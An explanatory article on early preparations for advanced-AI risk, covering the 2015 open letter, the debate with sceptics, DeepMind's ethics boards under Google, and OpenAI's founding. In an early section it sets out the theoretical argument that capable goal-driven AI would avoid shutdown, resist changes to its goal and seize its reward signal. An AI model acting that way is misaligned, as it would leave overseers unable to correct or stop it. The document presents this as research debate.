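# How organisations began preparing for advanced AI in the 2010s, and how those measures compare with later safety frameworks

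## What were the warnings about advanced AI, and who answered them?

Between 2014 and 2019, some companies, research institutes, governments and standards bodies adopted their first safeguards against the risks of advanced AI, meaning systems far more capable than those in use at the time. They set up oversight boards, wrote charters and statements of principle, started technical safety teams and, towards the end of the period, held some models back from release. Since 2023, AI developers have published safety frameworks, in which each company says which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

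The early measures followed a run of public warnings in 2014 and January 2015 about machines that nobody had built. Three terms need defining. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ and many writers of the period described the idea without using the name. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

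### From a wrong goal to a loss of control

The worry is older than the decade. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, quoted him in lecture slides that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hosts. A fuller version of the argument stands in a paper drafted by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. It runs roughly like this:

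1. People have to state a goal, and they can state the wrong one. Russell's textbook has a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It dumps its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor.
2. Whatever the goal leaves out is at risk. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, Russell wrote, it will often push the others to extreme values. Take a delivery planner scored on speed and fuel, with no term for the drivers' sleep. Every hour of lost sleep buys a little speed and costs nothing in the score, so the sleep goes.
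3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources. If a system selects whichever actions best complete its task, those actions will tend to include avoiding shutdown. They will also tend to include avoiding changes to the goal, since a system with a new goal would not finish the old task.
4. Capability makes all this worse. When a weak system has a bad goal, somebody notices and fixes it. A system that plans better than its operators may be able to stop them.

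Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist correction in this way. The four steps do not require malice, consciousness, or the runaway self-improvement ("intelligence explosion") that the mathematician Irving Good described in 1965, though self-improvement would leave people less time to react.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought that writing a better goal would be very hard in broad domains, and gave the law as their example. Nobody knew how to turn an entire body of law into a formula for a machine, and a literal version would work badly because legislators expect people to apply the law flexibly to individual cases. Training a system with rewards carries another risk, since a sufficiently capable system might take control of the reward signal.

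In 2015 this argument was theoretical. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark introduced its central steps with the words "it has been argued" and listed experiments on simple systems as future work. The third step also applies only to a system with a wide range of options. A chess program pursues its goal without guarding its power supply, because its only options are moves on a board. The argument was therefore not about the software of the day, which is one reason the people who built that software dismissed it so easily.

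### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

With the film *Transcendence* in cinemas, Hawking, Russell and colleagues, in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. The Independent ran the article on 1 May. The colleagues were the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. Their complaint was about neglect: outside a few non-profit institutes, four of which they named, they saw little serious research on the problem. (Tegmark belonged to one of the four, the Future of Life Institute.)

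In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a book on how superintelligent machines might arise and what they might do to human civilisation. Brundage (2015) reviewed it at length in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, for the journal *Futures*. When a group of intellectuals attacked Bostrom's ideas in an online discussion in autumn 2014, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) defended him and traced Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's remarks largely to his book. If MIRI was right, Musk and Hawking were largely repeating Bostrom's argument to large audiences rather than giving independent warnings.

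Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014. Kedmey (2014) reported his best-known phrase in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a longer quotation, in which Musk also said he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight, perhaps at both the national and the international level.

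Hawking followed on 2 December. Asked by the BBC about the new software that helped him speak, he said full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate while people evolved slowly. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time". Bill Gates voiced concern too in a Reddit question session on 28 January 2015, which Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported the same day. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later.

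### The open letter of January 2015

Musk wanted regulators, but Russell opposed regulation, at least of basic research. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, he wrote that no one in the field was calling for such regulation, which he thought infeasible and misdirected. He wanted the field to change its own goal from building intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and the first collective response was in line with his position.

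From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a volunteer-run non-profit, gathered researchers from universities and companies in San Juan, Puerto Rico. About 80 people took part, according to the Josef Korbel School of International Studies, which had a professor there. The organisers kept the press out and barred anyone from sharing another person's statements without permission (*AI conference*, Future of Life Institute, 2015). On 11 January they published an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports more than 70 initial signatories, and the number later passed 11,000.

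What the signatories asked for was research. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) they recommended more work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that such systems "must do what we want them to do". The letter has no call for a halt, a slowdown or a law, and the word "superintelligence" does not occur in it. The attached paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark begins with matters close at hand: jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then sorts the technical work under four headings:

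- verification (did I build the system right?)
- validity (did I build the right system?)
- security against manipulation by outsiders
- control (if I built it wrong, can I fix it?)

It only then turns to systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Its case for studying them is also modest. It requires only a non-negligible chance that researchers will build them, just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify home insurance.

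The letter was broad enough that people who disagreed about the dangers of AI could sign it. The signatories included Bostrom, Hawking, the three founders of the London laboratory DeepMind, and Musk, who within days gave the Future of Life Institute (2015) $10 million for research grants. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, though he thought an AI catastrophe extremely unlikely. So did Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft. The Week's *Bill Gates* article reports that Horvitz said later that month that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. The signatures are therefore good evidence that leading researchers thought safety research was worth doing, but poor evidence of how many expected to lose control of AI. The same institute asked for much more in a 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until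 there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

The best data on whether the warnings reached the public come from Fast and Horvitz (2016), *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million, and extracted the over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how relevant to AI and how optimistic it was, and mark which of a list of specific hopes and concerns it expressed.

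Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but by the end the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worry about AI's effect on jobs also rose sharply. Complaints that the field was making no progress had peaked in 1988 and then faded.

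The tripling rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period, fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they tested that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. The trend would still hold if the error rate were steady, and a classifier they trained on the newspaper data showed a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015.

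Part of the rise in the count is news coverage of the warnings themselves, because a paragraph reporting that Musk and Hawking are worried counts as a mention of the worry. This is the harder problem for Fast and Horvitz's reading of the count as a sign of growing public belief that dangerous AI might soon be possible. The trend began before those warnings, however. In 2009 the newspaper was already reporting on computer scientists who debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. They belonged to a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, co-chaired by Horvitz, whose members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research.

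### The sceptics and the replies to them

Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, was a sceptic who said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he argued that translation programs had already processed nearly every parallel English and Chinese text in existence, far more than any person could read, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that human learning works differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Since nobody had those algorithms, he saw no productive way to work on the danger, which he thought might be hundreds of years off. He worried more about lost jobs. A year later, Fortune (2016) reported, he told a conference audience that he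 did not object to committees studying the question but did not want to sit on one.

Russell answered the point about timing with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell told the story in an essay for Edge, the site that had hosted the attack on Bostrom. It is a weak argument, since many experts have also promised thinking machines within a generation and failed to produce them. But it does show that confident denials can fail quickly, which was enough for Russell's purpose. As CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reported, he asked only for a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal. Ng's stronger point was that no useful work was possible yet. In response, the research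 paper offered designs for systems that do not try to avoid being switched off.

LeCun had a different objection. In a Facebook post that Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes in full, he compared a world-conquering robot to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He thought that building one would take many stupid mistakes at once, and that it would not happen for decades in any case. He also denied that intelligence brings ambition. In remarks carried by City A.M.'s *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*, he said that the will to dominate is human and that only certain humans have it. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, again argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve.

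Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, agreed with LeCun that the timescale was decades and pointed out that Bostrom did too. He thought LeCun's point about ambition answered a claim that nobody had made. The concern was harmful side effects of ordinary goals, and a system can have a reason to stay switched on without any instinct for survival. The two sides disagreed about where self-preservation comes from. LeCun is right that engineers can leave it out if it comes only from evolution, but they would have to find a way to remove it if it follows from pursuing nearly any goal competently. Muehlhauser did not answer the point about brakes, which is the stronger half of LeCun's case because engineers do usually fit them. The reply available at the time was that nobody yet knew how to build brakes that a very capable system would have no reason to disable. LeCun had signed a letter asking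 for research on that kind of problem.

Organisations began to act while the argument was still going on. The table lists some of the main early measures. The first came before every warning described above, when Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, made an ethics board a requirement of Google's purchase of the company.

| Kind of organisation | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Company | January 2014 | DeepMind obtains an AI ethics board as a condition of its sale to Google; the firms do not announce whether it can do more than advise |
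| Company | June 2018 | Google publishes AI principles, a list of aims and limits for its work |
| Laboratory founded as a non-profit | December 2015 | OpenAI starts work |
| Laboratory founded as a non-profit | April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its charter |
| Laboratory founded as a non-profit | February to November 2019 | OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first |
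| University | December 2014 | Stanford announces its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence |
| Non-profit institute | January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the open letter and plans research grants |
| Government | October 2016 | The White House publishes a report on preparing for the future of AI |
| Standards body | March 2019 | The engineering association IEEE publishes the first full edition of its guidance on ethical design |
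| Intergovernmental body | May 2019 | Member governments of the OECD adopt AI principles |

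## What oversight did DeepMind seek when Google bought it, and what came of it?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and did not have to sell it. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, the company had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had outlined a plan to fund its research by designing games. But the research was aimed at AGI, and Google could offer more money and computing power for it than games were likely to bring in. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the conditions Google would have to accept in return.

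Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Three years later Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that Google's offer had not been the best financially. He said the founders accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board, though he added that he had not been privy to the details. If he was right, the founders gave up money partly for the board, which is some evidence that they wanted it for more than publicity.

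### The conditions of the sale

The ethics board was one condition of the sale. Neither company mentioned it in announcing the deal, and the public learned of it through a leak to the news site The Information. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed it. The other condition restricted how DeepMind's technology could be used. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, quotes Hassabis as saying that under the agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". This is Hassabis's description of the contract, not its text.

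The board's powers are much less clear. A commenter in *has someone had a polite word with them*, a discussion of the sale on the forum LessWrong, quoted a press report that the board would devise rules for how Google could use the technology. Tallinn spoke of a board that would "oversee and consult". Two years after the sale, the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) said the board's job was to monitor Google's advances in AI, and called its membership and work a mystery.

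Hodson reported, citing a person familiar with the transaction, that DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The contract, drafted by senior London barristers, put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the ethics board's control, so that Google could not take it unilaterally. Company law ordinarily lets a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares replace the directors and have the new ones hand over whatever it wants, and the agreement was meant to prevent this.

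Hodson's evidence for this was the word of that one unnamed person. A second unnamed source told him that all three founders sat on the board, which fits poorly with Tallinn's word "neutral". DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". Hodson's sources also gave no test for deciding when a system counts as AGI, and the board's reported power would not apply until somebody declared that AGI had arrived.

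### A meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's oversight board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, those present included Google co-founder Larry Page, Google chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Isaacson writes that the board never met again, and that Musk came away convinced that Google's leaders had no intention of limiting their own power. Isaacson's source for that was Musk's chief of staff at the time, so it is one side's impression. Musk, who was a member of the board, also soon had a stake in the matter, because in December 2015 he helped launch OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind.

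Hassabis gave a more positive account in public. At a press conference in January 2016, five months after the SpaceX meeting, The Guardian asked him whether DeepMind would release any information about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said. He added that the board was internal, that its purpose for the time being was largely to educate its own members about the issues, and that nothing worth announcing had happened.

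That was the only on-the-record answer The Guardian had received in three years of asking. A year later a spokesperson added that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI, and that bringing them up to speed took a lot of time. Other companies were more open. Lucid.AI, a small Texas company, had a six-person ethics board whose membership was public and included Murray Shanahan of Imperial College.

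Nick Bostrom, whose book had set off much of the public alarm about AI, defended the board's silence. He told The Guardian that because the board was meant for long-term issues, doing it well mattered more than doing it quickly. He could not think of another small group that had secured such a mechanism from a large buyer. This is a fair defence of a slow start, but it does not explain the secrecy. The board could have published its members' names while still learning its subject, and without the names nobody outside could judge whether it was independent of Google or of DeepMind's founders.

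### Plans for a more independent DeepMind

By then the founders wanted stronger oversight than the board could provide. Sebastian Mallaby describes this in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his book about Hassabis and DeepMind, and in a chapter of it published by the magazine *Colossus*. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's work, Suleyman was the founder most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board, but lacked the political skills to do it.

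One plan was a "3-3-3" board of nine people, with three from DeepMind, three from Google and three from outside both. A majority would take five votes, so each company would need two of the three outsiders to outvote the other. If all three outsiders sided with DeepMind, Google would lose six to three.

The plan was meant to stop Google from overruling the laboratory on a dangerous system. It would have restrained the founders just as much, which is a point in its favour, because people who want to build AGI are not neutral judges of whether to release it. Its weakness was that whoever chose the three outsiders would have had great influence over every disputed vote.

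Google had an obvious reason to refuse. It owned all of DeepMind and paid for its losses, and under the plan it would have kept paying while holding only a third of the votes.

Negotiators drew up a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet summarises the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contract. Most of it is usually not binding, so either side can still withdraw.

The more ambitious design was the "global interest company", which Suleyman described in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. DeepMind would have had a board of independent trustees, in addition to the directors who ran the business, and a legal duty to a mission wider than profit. The trustees would have addressed a weakness of the 3-3-3 plan, which was that a parent company can remove a board inside its subsidiary. Trustees with their own legal standing could refuse the parent and remain in office.

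The Wall Street Journal described the same general idea from unnamed sources in May 2021, in a report that Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes. The founders wanted, among other options, a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. (OpenAI's founders were having their own quarrel over who should control AGI in 2017.)

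Any such structure needed money, and the founders looked for some outside Google. The financial accounts that Hodson cites show that DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone in 2017 and lost £282 million, even after billing £54 million to other companies in the Alphabet group, Google's parent since 2015. Without its owner and biggest customer, DeepMind would have had to find well over £300 million a year. Investors providing that much would have wanted a return, so their money might have replaced one commercial pressure with another. Outside funding may have been useful mainly in the negotiation, because Google was more likely to listen to founders who had the money to leave.

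Google's reasons for keeping control of DeepMind grew stronger each year. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said from 2016 that the company was moving to an "AI-first" world. DeepMind, which Google might have treated as a research bet in 2014, was now close to the centre of its plans. Trustees with a duty to humanity could have kept DeepMind's best work out of Google's products, or licensed it on terms that Google disliked. Even an executive who shared the founders' worries about AGI might have been unable to justify that risk to shareholders.

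The founders, meanwhile, were losing bargaining power. They had made their strongest demands before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards, in Hodson's analysis, Hassabis relied on the loyalty of researchers who might leave with him, steady good publicity, and Larry Page's sympathy. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019. Hodson's sources also said that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale.

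Further terms in 2018 did not settle the matter either. Google called off the talks in April 2021, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Journal. They said Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge's report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Fudzilla reported that Suleyman, who had moved to Google the year before, had a seat on it.

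DeepMind first asked for a board that could restrain Google and ended with one made up mostly of Google's own executives. Such a board can still catch a careless project or a legal problem, and its members know the business. But it offers little protection against the danger the founders had in mind, a decision by those same executives.

### Two accounts of the same board

Hodson's 2019 article and Mallaby's 2026 account are hard to reconcile. Hodson reports that the founders had solid legal backing from the start to prevent Google from controlling AGI, while Mallaby reports that they asked for roughly that for years and did not get it. They would have had little reason to negotiate for this power if they already had it.

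Perhaps there was an agreement, but it covered only AGI, which did not yet exist, and gave DeepMind no say over anything built on the way there. The founders could have had a say over AGI and still wanted protection for their other work. Both accounts would then be true, and the talks would have been about the work the agreement didn't cover.

The agreement may instead have been real but hard to enforce. Hodson describes a contract between two companies, one of which then bought the other. If Google had broken it, DeepMind would have had to sue its sole shareholder, which could replace DeepMind's directors. The founders might also have been parties to the contract as individuals, which would have made it easier to enforce, but nobody has reported that they were.

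A third possibility is that Hodson's source exaggerated. The talks were still going on in early 2019, so someone close to DeepMind had a motive to tell a journalist that the founders' legal position was strong.

The first two explanations seem likelier than the third, because the source gave the contract's exact name and said who had drafted it, and DeepMind declined to comment rather than deny the story. But the claim that the board had *effective* control of AGI fits badly with the other evidence. Hassabis described a board whose members were still learning the issues. In 2021 he told staff that Google's executives would do the reviewing, and The Verge observed that the older board did not come up. Mallaby also had better access than Hodson, since Hassabis gave him long interviews but turned down Hodson's requests several times. However, this means Mallaby's version depends a good deal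 on Hassabis's memory.

### The panel for DeepMind Health

One DeepMind board did operate in public. In February 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, a division that made an app called Streams to warn doctors when a hospital patient was getting worse. The work required sensitive records from Britain's National Health Service, so he created an Independent Review Panel. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement of its findings. Its members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Eileen Burbidge, the chair of Tech City UK. They were unpaid and had no contracts, and Suleyman said they would be free to speak publicly about what they saw.

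Panel members could examine and comment, but they had no power to stop anything. Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service, left the panel in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board and vote on its decisions but don't run the business. Suleyman scoffed, according to the same people. DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of the incident.

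Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament who chaired the panel, told Hodson that its members' freedom from any duty of confidentiality made its governance more radical than Bracken had expected. Huppert had a point, because a critic with a platform can publicly embarrass a company whose secrets a voting director would usually have to keep. But this works only if the company minds being embarrassed, and only until it decides that the embarrassment is worth accepting.

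In its second annual report, in June 2018, the panel pressed DeepMind Health to be clearer about how it would make money and about its relationship with Alphabet. Five months later, on 13 November, DeepMind announced that the division would become part of a new unit, Google Health. Hodson cites documents, released under freedom of information law, which show that the partner hospitals had three days' notice.

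Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied to Hodson that no contracts had moved yet, that none would move without the hospitals' consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not let Google use the data elsewhere. This reply answered the narrow worry about data but not the panel's question about independence, which the merger had settled in Google's favour.

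The panel closed in April 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* reported persistent disputes over the panel's effectiveness. The legal finding about Streams came from the government's information commissioner, who ruled that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in its handling of patient data. The commissioner had statutory powers and did not need DeepMind's permission to use them.

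### What happened to the ban on military use

The condition against military and intelligence work lasted longer, at least in name. Google adopted a weapons pledge of its own in 2018 and dropped it in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He said afterwards that the company's principles had not changed. Turner, who was still at DeepMind, pointed out to colleagues that the two statements could not both be true.

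In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose", as Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported. The contract says that the models are not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote on X that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation and only signals that such uses would be unwelcome, as The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported. Google also promised to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. A Google spokesperson described the deal as an extension of an existing agreement and said that the company still opposed those two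 uses without human oversight.

Read literally, the 2014 condition rules out this deal, because Google DeepMind, which grew out of the company Google bought, develops Gemini, Google's main family of models. Whether the condition still had any legal force by 2026 is unknown. It also shared a weakness with the reported agreement on AGI. If Google broke either one, the only company with an obvious right to complain was DeepMind, which Google owned.

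Staff tried persuasion instead. More than 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, signed a letter against classified work. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight methods and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner writes that junior colleagues gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied. He learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in and urged employees to trust them.

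### Hassabis's verdict and the case against it

According to Mallaby, the years of negotiation convinced Hassabis that governance structures do not produce safety, and that it is better for someone who cares about safety to take part in a company's decisions. Turner thinks DeepMind was a failed experiment in responsible corporate governance.

Hassabis's view has some merit. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had so far interfered little with DeepMind's main research, although there was no sign that an ethics board had done anything to prevent it. Hassabis's standing with Page and with his own researchers seems to have given DeepMind the protection that the founders wanted from the board. People inside a company also learn of problems early, while outside experts need a lot of time to get up to speed, as DeepMind's spokesperson said in 2017.

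The founders had wanted a protection that did not depend on who held which job, but personal influence can be lost when jobs change. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, reports directly to Pichai. Employees saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, according to Sen (2026) in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*. Nobody has shown that safety had anything to do with the change, and delayed models and a run of departures are enough to explain it. Hassabis may also keep plenty of influence in his new posts.

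An insider's influence also protects only the commitments that person still supports. Hassabis negotiated the ban on military use, and eleven years later he co-wrote the post that removed Google's own weapons pledge. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but a board with a veto would at least have made him give them to somebody who could refuse. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a longer version of his account, Turner puts part of his criticism under the heading "Building a world-reshaping technology on personal trust".

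The bigger problem with Hassabis's verdict is that DeepMind never tested a board with real power. Outsiders have not seen the ethics board use any power, Google rejected the designs that would have bound it, and the health panel could only publish its opinion. This history shows that boards without power do not restrain an owner, but not whether a powerful board would have made DeepMind safer. Such a board might well have been ignorant, timid or wrong.

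Suleyman kept more faith in legal structures, at least for a while. He set up his next company, Inflection AI, as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That structure bound the company but not its staff, most of whom left with him for Microsoft in 2024.

Hassabis still wants outside oversight. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator that oversees American stockbrokers under a government agency (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Independent members would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed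 in the United States. The body could then block releases, a power that DeepMind's own boards are not known to have had, and Google could not take that power away.

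## How did OpenAI try to build safeguards into its legal form and charter?

OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, began in December 2015 as a non-profit with no owner, whereas DeepMind's founders spent years trying to restrain an owner they had already accepted. OpenAI's founders published a charter in 2018 and in 2019 added a company whose investors could earn only a limited return. Their private reasoning is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, one of the founders, later sued the others, and the case, *Musk v. Altman*, brought years of emails into court in 2026. Musk and OpenAI each publicised the passages that helped their own side, so some of the best-known ones need to be read in context.

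### Why the founders chose a non-profit

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the technology would belong to the world through a non-profit and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence.

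A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology philanthropists Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built, and whoever ran the team would probably stay off the board. Musk agreed to all of it, but little of the plan survived. By 2019 staff could hold a stake in OpenAI itself, and its chief executive, chief scientist and chief technology officer all sat on the board.

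The founders also discussed a veto over dangerous releases. In October 2015 Altman proposed a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything potentially dangerous, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In November he planned to write into the bylaws that technology which might compromise humanity's safety needed the board's consent before release, and to mention the rule in researchers' contracts. It is unclear whether that clause reached the final bylaws. The clause would have given the board a clearer power than any DeepMind's ethics board is known to have had. But the first three directors were to be Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, the laboratory's research director, so the people building the technology would also have been approving its release.

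Musk was less sure about the legal form. He answered the November plan by suggesting an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it, though in another email that month he favoured an independent non-profit that would keep any surplus in reserve. Publicly, OpenAI explained in *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) that a laboratory without financial obligations could concentrate on doing good for everyone. The form also helped with hiring, since the founders could not match Google's pay. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

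The announcement named funders who had committed $1 billion. Musk had chosen that figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and he had promised to provide whatever other donors did not. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024) in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*.

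Under American law, a non-profit of this kind has no shareholders. It can earn money and pay salaries, but it cannot distribute a surplus to owners, and it must use its assets for its charitable purpose. Its directors owe their duty to that purpose, so no investor can sue them for shelving a profitable product. This removes one pressure to release something dangerous, but researchers may still want to be first or fear what a rival will do, and Altman's opening email was about a rival. The directors also judge for themselves what the purpose requires, and directors of such bodies often choose their own successors. A state attorney general can take them to court on behalf of humanity, the intended beneficiary, which cannot sue for itself, but judges seldom overrule directors who give an honest reason for a decision.

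### The 2017 dispute over control

OpenAI's first problem was a shortage of money. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that it needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that building AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. Musk was already saying that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer. On the night of 11 August, when OpenAI's software beat a leading professional at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

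Everyone involved was prepared to create a for-profit company, but they disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. In September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, proposed giving him 51.2% and about 11% each to Altman and themselves, so they were willing to accept his majority ownership. But Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, had told Musk in August that their one fixed demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

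His own plan appears in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, when he would have a quarter of the votes. However, adding any director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Musk's four appointees, if they voted together, could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. (So could the other three, but they would have had no reason to.)

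Brockman and Sutskever pulled out in an email on 20 September. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended, and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they replied that a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, and asked why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk ended the talks within minutes and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018.

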